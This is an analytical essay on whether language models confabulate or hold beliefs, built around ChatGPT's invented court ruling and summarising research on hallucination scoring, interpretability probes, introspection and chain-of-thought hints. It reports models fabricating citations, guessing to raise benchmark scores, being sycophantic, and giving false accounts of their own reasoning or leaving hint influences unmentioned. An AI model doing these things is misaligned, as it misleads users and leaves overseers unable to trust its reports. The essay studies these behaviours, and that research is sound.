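An examiner who wants guessing to be worthwhile only above a confidence of *t* should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the penalty is 9 points.

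*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, shows how the usual scoring can mislead. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini ranked higher on accuracy because it had slightly more correct answers.

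The researchers then tried a simple remedy on four leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the remedy. When the researchers stated the scoring rules in the question and scored the answers by those rules, the models did better with the remedy than without it.

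This is good evidence that ordinary scoring discourages a useful remedy, but weaker evidence that scoring caused the guessing in the first place, since nobody trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Another result suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. The models declined more often when the stated penalty was higher, but Kalai and colleagues found that with penalties of 3 or 9 all four still scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question. A student who guessed only to raise his score would have stopped once guessing lowered it, unless he badly overestimated his chances of being right.

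### When a name is familiar

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported a possible mechanism for some of these errors. They traced how patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, affected one another and the model's answers. One group of patterns, active by default when somebody asked a question, favoured declining to answer. A familiar name activated other patterns, which suppressed the refusal.

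The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it could not tell. But after the researchers artificially activated the patterns for a familiar name, it answered that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can apparently happen without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not name anything he wrote. A model usually has the relevant facts when a name is familiar, so familiarity is a useful but unreliable guide to whether it has them.

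Schnider's patients made a seemingly similar mistake when they took familiar pictures from an earlier series for ones they had just seen. In both cases, familiarity replaces a more specific check. But the Anthropic team studied a handful of examples in one model, and their method captures only part of what happens inside it. We also don't know whether the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used had a default refusal that a familiar airline's name could suppress.

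### Spontaneous and provoked errors in a model

Some researchers have applied clinical ideas about confabulation to language models directly. *The Character of Confabulation* uses Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation to classify 200 answers to trivia questions from a very small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. It relies on three measurements:

- how strongly the model favoured the words it produced over the alternatives, as a stand-in for confident delivery
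- how much the answer elaborated
- the gap between the confidence that the model reported and its actual confidence, as a stand-in for failed self-monitoring

Confident, elaborate inventions counted as spontaneous, and brief wrong answers counted as provoked. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with people's labels for 50 of the answers.

The model had an optional reasoning mode, in which it wrote out intermediate steps before answering. Without reasoning, it declined to answer 69 per cent of the questions and got 3 per cent right. With reasoning, it attempted all of them and got 17 per cent right, but 66 per cent of its answers were confabulations (29 per cent spontaneous and 37 per cent provoked).

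The labels fit Kopelman's types badly. He called a confabulation spontaneous if it arose without prompting, but every answer in this study was a reply to a question, so all of them were provoked by his criterion. The more useful finding is that a change of setting turned a model that mostly declined to answer into one that mostly invented answers. The model had learned the same knowledge in both conditions, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the difference. This fits the exam analogy, since attempting every question produced more correct answers along with many more false ones. But the study tested only one model, which was far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

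### Telling one's own words from someone else's

Another clinical idea is reality monitoring, the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. Psychologists have linked failures of this ability to both delusions and confabulation. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested it in six downloadable models from the Gemma and Llama families.

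The researchers tested each model with word pairs. For some pairs, they supplied both words and the model had to repeat the second. For others, they supplied only the first and the model had to produce the second. The model then had to say where the second word had come from.

When the question followed immediately, all six models identified their own words correctly every time. This was easy because the word appeared just before the question. In a second experiment, the models went through a whole block of pairs before answering any questions about sources. Their average accuracy fell to 47.6 per cent for words they had produced and 66.4 per cent for words the researchers had supplied. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50 per cent. The models' stated confidence also no longer depended on whether an answer was correct.

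Telling the models after each answer whether they were right raised their accuracy on their own words from 38 to 57 per cent, but lowered their accuracy on supplied words from 76 to 57 per cent. Feedback therefore made them less likely to say that a word had been supplied, but no better at the task overall.

People make the same kind of mistake in tests like this, often taking words they imagined for words they were shown. The similarity is therefore partly to healthy people, so it is weak evidence about whether models resemble patients.

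The result may still help explain ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz. If he asked about *Varghese* in the same conversation, ChatGPT produced its reply from text that included its own earlier descriptions of the ruling. A model that does not reliably distinguish its own output from the user's input could treat its invention as established information. Ranjan and colleagues warn of this danger but did not test it with false statements.

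### Missing knowledge and knowledge that goes unused

The stroke patient BM had stored the information that her arm was paralysed, but she usually could not use that information. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask language models the same question in different words to try to distinguish knowledge the models have but don't use from knowledge they lack.

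If a model gives a wrong answer, they try up to 30 rephrasings, several sets of instructions and different settings for how the model chooses its words. None of these adds information about the answer. They then sort the error as follows:

- If any version produces the correct answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The model had the knowledge but did not use it.
- If every version produces a confident wrong answer, the error is a *confabulation*. The knowledge is missing or out of reach.
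- If no version is correct but the model admits uncertainty in at least one, the response does not count as a hallucination.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer two, although they know it was Noah.

About ten rephrasings were enough for fairly stable labels. Kim and colleagues then used the labels to compare 14 existing methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The methods for reducing them worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This makes sense if a confabulation reflects a gap in the model's knowledge, because new wording doesn't add the missing knowledge.

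The test treats a single correct answer as enough to show that the model "has" the knowledge, but with so many attempts some correct answers will be lucky guesses. For a typical semantic illusion, only about 17 per cent of the rephrasings produced the correct answer with one model and 13 per cent with another. We would not conclude that someone knew a country's capital if she named it correctly once in seven attempts. Kim and colleagues point out that the opposite mistake is also possible, because one more rephrasing might have produced an answer that they classed as missing.

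Other AI researchers use "confabulation" differently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without sufficient knowledge and that change arbitrarily when someone repeats the question. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai are probably confabulations in both senses. But a model that learned a popular myth from its training text might repeat it every time, which only Kim and colleagues would call a confabulation.

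### Whether the comparison misleads

The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry argued in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* (2024) that such comparisons are misleading. The evidence from humans gives their conclusion some support.

When Schnider's group asked confabulating patients about things that do not exist, the patients could leave the gap in their knowledge unfilled. Commercial chatbots have often failed to do this. Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". On this point the chatbots resemble the popular idea of confabulation as gap-filling more than they resemble the patients. AI researchers often describe confabulation this way. Kim and colleagues, for instance, explain the clinical term as a false story that bridges a gap in knowledge.

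The causes also differ. FD confabulated because a stroke had damaged her brain, and her doctors could compare her with people whose brains were intact. A language model produces an invented ruling by the same process as a correct citation, so calling the error a symptom wrongly suggests a fault that a developer could find and repair. The clinical term may also lead people to expect other features of the human disorder, such as memory loss.

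The best reply is that "confabulation" has never referred to a single mechanism. PS had a surgically divided brain and the stocking shopper had a healthy one, yet we call both confabulators because each sincerely gave an ill-grounded reason without realising it was ill-grounded. If the label fits people with such different brains, a difference in mechanism is not enough to exclude a language model.

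The comparison has also been useful, because a test that Ranjan and colleagues took from research on human memory revealed a weakness that ordinary tests of factual accuracy would miss. But this reply supports only a comparison between patterns of answers. It gives no reason to expect that what helps a patient will help a model, or that patients and models make errors for the same reason. It also leaves out the condition of believing what one says, which FD, PS and the shopper all met.

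## Whether the chatbot believed the rulings it invented

Hirstein's definition of confabulation requires a person to believe what she claims. If ChatGPT did not believe that *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* existed, it had no irrational belief about the ruling, however bad its answer was. If it did believe this, the belief could be irrational only if reasons can count for or against what ChatGPT believes. Dennett was willing to credit thermostats with beliefs, but people don't call a thermostat irrational when it malfunctions.

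Philosophers disagree about what it takes to believe something, and how strongly the evidence suggests that language models have beliefs depends on the standard used. On one view, a model believes a claim if it speaks and acts as a believer would. On another, it believes the claim if assuming that it does is the best way to predict its behaviour. A stricter view requires a state inside the model that represents the claim as true and drives its behaviour.

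### Saying it and acting on it

ChatGPT had some of the dispositions that Schwitzgebel would look for in someone who believed in *Varghese*. It cited the ruling, described it and said it was real when Schwartz asked. But these are all things it said, and double bookkeeping shows that people don't always act on what they say they believe. A chatbot that only writes text can't act physically, but people can ask it to make decisions and compare those decisions with what it says is true.

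In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) made this comparison for nine models. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result. They asked each model 16 separate questions about every case, three about how likely something was and thirteen that required a decision.

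Suppose a model thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a patient has a disease. If its instructions are to test anyone whose chance is above 20 per cent, it should order the test. It should also order the test if missing a case is four times as bad as testing a healthy person. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not, because the expected gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1, or 0.25 points. If the bet wins only 2 points, the model should decline, because the expected loss is 0.25 points.

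Smolin and Wilder represented a model's belief about each case by a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1. They assumed that it affected each decision as follows:

log-odds of deciding yes = α + β × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The parameter β measures how closely the model's decisions follow its belief. If β is large, the model switches sharply from no to yes as its belief passes a certain threshold. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and then used it to predict the others.

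For the strongest models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one made no noticeable difference. So the probabilities the strong models gave were a good guide to their decisions, and vice versa.

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argued that chatbots do not use the knowledge they display to guide what they say, and that more training will not change this. Smolin and Wilder's results count against this as a general claim, but Broersen could still be right about invented facts. For example, DeepSeek guessed Kalai's birthday even though his team had told it to answer only if it knew.

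Nobody asked ChatGPT a set of questions like this about *Varghese*. Useful questions would have been how likely the ruling was to exist, whether a lawyer should file the citation unchecked, and whether ChatGPT would accept a bet that the ruling existed. If it had answered 95 per cent and then turned down an even bet, its choice would not have matched its stated confidence, as with the man who bought an ice cream among his supposed assassins.

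### The best way to predict it

Philosophers call Dennett's predictive standard "interpretationism". Smolin and Wilder tested it more strictly by changing how they posed a decision. They fitted their formula to two versions of the decision, such as a probability threshold and a penalty for each kind of error, then predicted the answers to the third, the bet. They also fitted it to two subject areas and predicted answers in the third.

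The strongest models remained highly predictable, but the weaker ones did not, partly because they answered equivalent questions differently. For example, they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it wasn't worded as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a cautious person might also dislike betting.

This is good evidence that the idea of belief is useful for predicting how strong models behave in tasks of this kind. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models really believe anything. Their tasks also differed from Schwartz's request. Each concerned a yes-or-no question, and the prompt supplied relevant information, such as the patient's details. Schwartz wanted ChatGPT to name rulings, and his prompt contained nothing that it could have used to work out a docket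 number.

If we suppose that ChatGPT believed in *Varghese*, we can predict its later assurances but not the muddled text of the ruling, because someone with a particular case in mind would be unlikely to change the claimant halfway through. If we suppose instead that ChatGPT was writing what usually follows a request for case law, we can predict the realistic citation, the muddled story and the assurances. Interpretationism therefore gives little reason to say that ChatGPT believed in the ruling while writing it.

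The chatbot may have come closer to believing in the ruling after inventing it. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in a model's answers about a case depended on which line of reasoning came before them. The model's weights, the numbers developers set during training that determine how it responds, were the same throughout. So what a model believes, if it believes anything, can depend on the conversation.

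Once ChatGPT had described *Varghese* to Schwartz, it may have been disposed to affirm the ruling in that conversation but not in a new one. If so, saying simply that ChatGPT believed in the ruling would be misleading, because other people using it at the time were not talking to something that shared the belief.

### States inside the model

Two systems could give the same answers for different reasons, so some researchers look for beliefs inside the model. They train a probe, a small program, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement it is processing is true. In 2023 two teams reported that their probes worked. One team, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, wrote of extracting the model's "internal belief". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how philosophers have influenced this research.

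The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes did not work reliably on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state can carry information about the truth without being a belief, because the system may never use the information. Tree rings, for example, carry information about past droughts, but trees have no beliefs about them. A belief has to cause behaviour that makes sense given what the belief is about.

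Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2024 with new sets of statements, and altered the model's internal states to check whether its output changed as expected. In 2025 Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four requirements for belief. They added that a state can meet these to varying degrees, so there may be no sharp line between having a belief and lacking one.

The patterns that Anthropic's researchers activated in Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly affect its behaviour, since activating them made the model say that Michael Batkin played chess. But these patterns seem to indicate that a name is familiar, rather than represent it as true that Batkin plays chess. If something similar happened with *Varghese*, the state that caused the chatbot to invent the ruling was not a belief in it.

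Nobody probed the version of ChatGPT that Schwartz used. If a reliable probe had found a state that represented the ruling as real, and that state had driven ChatGPT's answers, we would have strong evidence of a belief. If the probe had found that ChatGPT represented the ruling as invented, its assurances would look more like lies or role-play. If ChatGPT had neither state, it had no belief about the ruling by this standard.

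### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that a chatbot's output is bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, and that a chatbot that makes false claims is neither lying nor hallucinating. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town's residents that its people are what make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

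Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, from "soft" bullshit, which requires no such intention. They think ChatGPT produces the soft kind even if it has no mental states, because its developers designed it to produce text that looks truthful and it cannot care whether the text is true.

Whether this excludes belief depends on what indifference is. The politician may believe that the residents are wonderful and not care whether that's true. But on Hicks and colleagues' account, as Fisher describes it, a speaker is indifferent if he has no attitude at all towards whether what he says is true. A bullshitter in this sense can't believe what he says. We would then have to know that ChatGPT had no belief about *Varghese* before we could call its answer bullshit, so calling it bullshit can't be evidence that it had none.

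Fisher instead objects that if models have no mental states, it is doubtful that they say anything at all, because saying something normally requires an intention. The wind, for example, isn't saying "shhh" when it blows through the trees. She therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't mention mental states. A system does this when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true.

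In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. She knew of no such incident, but ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 at which Major climbed out of the water soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same question differently, saying there was no record of this. Fisher thinks a model that checked its answers would no longer be bullshitting, even if it used poor sources and still made mistakes. But she adds that other users could still get false stories from similar prompts, so ChatGPT probably still had no reliable way to check its answers.

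Fisher's definition fits *Varghese* well. Schwartz asked a factual question, and there is no sign that ChatGPT checked its answer against anything. The definition also separates his case from errors in legal research tools that search real documents first. A tool that misreports a ruling it has found has made an ordinary mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to classify, because its default refusal is a sort of check, but the check depends on whether a name is familiar.

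### Make-believe and played characters

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for the stronger claim that what models produce has no literal meaning, because a text has literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, ChatGPT's statements about *Varghese* would be much like delusions as Berrios understood them, empty speech acts that express no belief.

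But Schwartz and the judge both understood what ChatGPT had written. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) tries to explain how people can understand and learn from text that has no literal meaning. He argues that they treat it as meaningful within a game of make-believe, as a child treats a doll as a baby. People can learn about the real world from such games. Someone using a pocket calculator, for example, treats it as though it answered questions, and so learns the answers to real sums.

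Mallory applies this to ELIZA, an early program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary probably wasn't deluded. She could know that ELIZA was a program and still want privacy while she typed about personal matters, just as a theatregoer can cry over a character's death.

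On this account, "ChatGPT believed that *Varghese* existed" is true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true. The chatbot is a fictional character, distinct from the software. Schwartz took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, so he made no mistake about its mind. He used it to learn about the world, as people use a calculator, but it was not reliable enough for that.

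Mallory's make-believe account concerns what the text means. He treats whether the network behind the text represents anything as a separate question. A parrot's brain may represent its surroundings even if its words mean nothing. Likewise, the account does not rule out that a model could have beliefs its text does not express.

Another possibility is that the model itself plays a character. Developers train it to write as a helpful assistant, and a knowledgeable assistant would be able to cite case law. An actor who plays Brutus can say that Caesar was ambitious without believing it. Similarly, the assistant character might believe that *Varghese* is a real case even though the model does not. Smolin and Wilder mention that a model's beliefs could belong to the model as a whole, to the model in a particular conversation, or to the model in a particular role. Their method could show how much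 a model's answers change with its role, but they compared only different lines of reasoning.

The comparison with an actor is imperfect because we can ask the actor after the play what he really thinks of Caesar, while a chatbot might answer such a question in character. To show that a model's beliefs differ from its character's, researchers would probably need evidence from inside the model, such as a probe that classified the ruling as invented while the assistant said it was real.

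### An argument that models do not think

Suppose that ChatGPT did have a belief about the ruling. The belief could be irrational only if ChatGPT was capable of reasoning, whether well or badly. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, deny that it thinks at all. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

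The argument is valid, because its premises imply that if ChatGPT thought, it would be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the reasons for each premise in *How LLMs Might Think*. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if, in most cases, the premises it reasons from entail or support its conclusions. They support the argument's first premise with a version of the rationality constraint. They argue that if something never responded correctly to its evidence, we should conclude that it was not a thinker rather than that it was an extremely irrational one.

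They defend the second premise by arguing that ChatGPT would always be drawing conclusions about the world from premises about words, such as how often "Paris" follows "the capital of France is", and that a fact about words does not establish a fact about France.

This defence is not very convincing. Gottlieb and colleagues mention research suggesting that models represent both words and the world, and such a model would have premises besides facts about words. Facts about words can also be evidence. A person who knew no geography but saw the same sentence about Paris in thousands of books would have an excellent reason to believe it, if she also had reason to think most of the books were accurate.

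Gottlieb and colleagues argue against the first premise instead. Stoljar and Zhang use "irrational" to mean making bad inferences, but a bad inference is still an inference. When a pupil makes a mistake in a proof, for example, her teacher concludes that she reasoned badly, not that she made no inference. Anything that makes inferences is thinking, so an irrational language model would be a thinker.

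They check that this holds on several theories of inference, including one by the philosopher Cameron Buckner that counts some animal judgments as inferences. Some lions have learned that they can safely attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness that attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe gets kicked in the head, but she has still made an inference.

Gottlieb and colleagues are right about individual mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang were discussing something that never reasons well. The teacher can recognise the pupil's mistake as an inference because the rest of the proof shows what the pupil was trying to do. If each line were unrelated to the one before it, the teacher might well doubt that the pupil was inferring anything. A system that gets everything wrong might still be thinking badly, but it is hard to see what would justify saying so. Current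 models get a great deal right, so we can learn little about them from this extreme case.

### Reasons and associations

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one thought with another, which would make their thinking arational rather than irrational.

They distinguish association from inference by how each can change. Someone who has vomited after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick whenever she smells it. She will still feel sick at the smell even if she learns that the lutefisk was covered in poison and the dish itself was harmless. The association may fade if she smells lutefisk many times without becoming ill (extinction), or change if she repeatedly smells it along with something pleasant (counterconditioning). A conclusion she had inferred, however, should change when she gets a good reason to give it up.

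Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a step from one thought to another is probably an association if only extinction or counterconditioning, not reasons, can directly change it. They then consider four ways of changing what a model does.

| Method | Effect | How Gottlieb and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on more text | Word sequences that are rare in the new text become less likely | Extinction |
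| Training on people's ratings | Answers that people rate badly become less likely | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the model picks words | All answers become more or less varied | Not a direct change to any particular step |
| Chatting | The user supplies information, and the answer changes | Not a response to reasons |

Chatting is the difficult case, because the model appears to respond to a reason. If a user tells it that Baltimore is not in Texas, it may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a person can act for a reason only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, which chatting does not change. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user tells it, so this can't be its reason for changing the answer.

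The argument's weak point is its claim that every belief must be in the weights. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, answers that followed the same line of reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different lines, although the weights never changed. If a belief is whatever makes a system's answers predictable in this way, models acquire beliefs during a conversation. Similarly, suppose a doctor tells a patient with Korsakoff syndrome that it is raining. The patient asks for an umbrella, but ten minutes later he has forgotten the whole conversation. It would be strange to deny that he believed it was raining just because he formed no lasting memory of it.

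Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that chatting only gives the model a different starting point and does not change how it gets from one thought to the next. But reasons usually affect people this way too. If I tell someone that a bridge is closed, she takes another route because she has a new premise, and her way of reasoning stays the same.

Still, a model that changes its answer after hearing a reason may not be responding to the reason. It might just be telling the user what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. To test for this, someone could tell ChatGPT in one conversation that the docket number of *Varghese* belongs to another case, and in another only that they dislike the ruling. If ChatGPT withdrew the ruling as readily in both, it would not be responding to reasons. If it withdrew the ruling only after hearing about the docket number, association would be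 a poor description of what it did.

Gottlieb and colleagues admit that one ability of language models does not look much like associative learning. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Given different pairs, it would change its answer at once, without the repeated exposure that extinction requires. Their conclusion therefore seems too strong for language models in general, though association may well explain how ChatGPT came up with the name "Varghese".

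### Lessons from delusions

ChatGPT had no evidence for the ruling, and its account of the case was inconsistent. Delusions often have the same faults. If those faults don't prevent delusions from being beliefs, they can't by themselves rule out beliefs in a language model.

This removes an objection to saying that ChatGPT believed in the ruling, but gives no reason to say it. We do have reasons to say that patients believe their delusions, since they usually speak sincerely, feel convinced, and have many ordinary beliefs as well. We can't assume that ChatGPT was sincere, because sincerity means saying what one believes.

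Ganapini's test, whether people try to remove a conflict once they notice it, is also harder to apply to a model. If a user had pointed out that Susan Varghese had turned into Anish, ChatGPT might well have apologised and offered an explanation. But it learned to write from text by people who apologise and explain when they notice a mistake, so it could have produced that reply without being troubled by the conflict.

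The less we require of a belief, the easier it is to call the output irrational. If being ready to affirm something is enough, ChatGPT, during its conversation with Schwartz, believed *Varghese* was a real case, and the belief had no support. If a belief must also respond to evidence and guide decisions, we have no evidence that ChatGPT had a belief to criticise. Two people could therefore agree about everything ChatGPT did and would have done in other circumstances, but disagree about whether it had an irrational belief, because they mean different things by "belief".

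### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| No belief | ChatGPT's statements and decisions about the ruling did not fit together, or its text did not express anything it took to be true |
| An irrational belief | They did fit together, and ChatGPT could respond to reasons but held on to the ruling without good ones |
| An arational state | ChatGPT had something like a belief, but reasons could not have changed it |
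| A reasonable guess stated as fact | ChatGPT was uncertain, had good reason to guess, and did not say that it was guessing |

"No belief" best describes ChatGPT's state when it wrote the ruling, because we can explain the text without supposing that ChatGPT had a particular case in mind.

The idea of a reasonable guess fits other errors better than it fits the invented rulings. When a test rewards guessing, a model that is 60 per cent sure of an answer is right to give it. Its estimate may be accurate, and its only fault is leaving out "probably". But an invented name, court and docket number had almost no chance of matching a real ruling, so they were a bad guess when Schwartz had asked for rulings he could cite in court.

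ChatGPT's later assurances are harder to judge. By then its description of *Varghese* was probably part of the conversation, and ChatGPT affirmed the ruling consistently enough to meet a low standard for belief. To tell whether this was an irrational belief or an arational state, someone would have had to give ChatGPT a good reason to doubt the ruling and see whether its answer changed. As far as the court's opinion shows, Schwartz only asked whether the case was real.

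## A language model's false account of how it did a sum

Nobody looked inside ChatGPT while it was inventing *Varghese*, so we can only guess how it produced the ruling. Researchers at Anthropic did look inside a model that made a much smaller false statement, about how it had done a sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9.

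Schools teach addition this way, and the method does give 95. But the researchers traced the calculation and found that the model had used a different method.

### Two routes to 95

The model worked out the approximate size of the answer and its last digit separately:

1. One route used rough numbers. It added something near 36 to something near 60 and arrived at a total near 92.
2. The other route used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
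3. The model combined the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough route only has to get within 5 of the true total to identify the right one. The method also never has to carry a 1, because the estimate already includes whatever carrying would add.

The model's explanation was partly right, because it did use the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1 or added the tens digits.

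### How far to trust the trace

A single neuron in a language model usually does several unrelated jobs, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a "replacement model" to imitate Haiku using 30 million simpler units called features, a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They worked out what each feature stood for from when it was active. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another on the way to the answer.

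The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test such hypotheses, the researchers changed the activity inside Haiku itself. In one test, Haiku had to complete a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. It seemed to predict the year partly by adding 36 to 1959, and the feature for "6 + 9" was active, just as in the sum. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as we would expect, since 9 and 9 make a number ending in 8.

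Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model. We can be fairly confident that Haiku used a last-digit route, but less confident that it did not also carry the 1, because the method could have missed that step.

The researchers traced the answer, 95, again in the longer conversation where they asked for an explanation, and found the same features. They did not trace the explanation itself. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. This is plausible, but the trace does not establish it.

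### A word the model never chose

If a model could never draw on its earlier internal activity, it would have no way to report how it had done a sum. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) describes an experiment suggesting that models sometimes can. It went as follows:

1. The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall and asked which word came to mind.
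2. They did not let the model answer. They wrote "bread" in its place, as though the model had said it.
3. They asked whether it had meant to say that. It typically apologised and called the word an accident.
4. They repeated the exchange, but this time they added the pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's activity while it processed the sentence. The model now said that it had meant to say "bread".

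To find the pattern, they recorded the model's activity when someone asked it about bread and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words.

The model also invented a reason, saying it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" came after a line about a crooked painting. It then backed away from this explanation, much as HW agreed that his story about adopting four children sounded strange. In another example, the invented reason was more plausible and the model stood by it.

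The full paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. The model called the inserted word an accident less often when the researchers planted the matching pattern than when they planted nothing or the pattern for another word. The effect was significant only when they planted the pattern around the model's middle layers. Planting it later, while the model was processing the question about what it had meant, had no similar effect, so the answer depended on the model's state before the word appeared.

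The paper shows the size of the drop only in charts, without giving numbers. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the newest of the nine commercial Claude models in the study, had the largest drops, and many of the others had smaller ones.

Opus 4.1 was wrong to say that it had produced the word, but it was relying on a record of its own earlier activity that the researchers had tampered with. Its claim may even have been close to the truth. In a related experiment, models often named the planted word when asked what came to mind, so Opus 4.1 might have said "bread" even if no one had inserted it. This is uncertain, because the layer that worked best in the related experiment had no effect in this one.

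### Evidence for and against self-knowledge

In the same study, researchers asked models whether they could detect a planted pattern, described to them as a "thought". The researchers told each model that half of the trials would contain one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20 per cent of the time. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing something before it mentioned the word. None of the commercial models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without one. The planted patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

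The failures show that this ability is limited. After the researchers planted "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The planted pattern had influenced the reply, but the reply did not report it. Similarly, the snowy scene guided PS's left hand to the shovel, but he could not say that it had.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the test on large open-source models and found that they could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was best when the model was playing the assistant role it learned in later training,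 so the researchers think most of the ability comes from that training.

Detecting a planted word is very different from explaining a calculation. A study by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites, comes closer to testing such explanations. They trained two OpenAI models to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different considerations. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own decisions, and further training made their reports more accurate. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's survey, by contrast, could not say what had influenced their choice.

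The paper also cites contrary evidence from Song and colleagues, who found that a model predicts its own outputs no better than expected, given that models are generally good at predicting similar models. If so, a model could predict itself accurately without any special access to its own workings. Nisbett and Wilson argued much the same about people.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Haiku gave its explanation after the answer. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so their stated reasoning may be a better guide to what influenced them. Researchers have tested this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check for any mention of the hint in its chain of thought. Anthropic compares giving the hint to passing a student a note with the answer before an exam.

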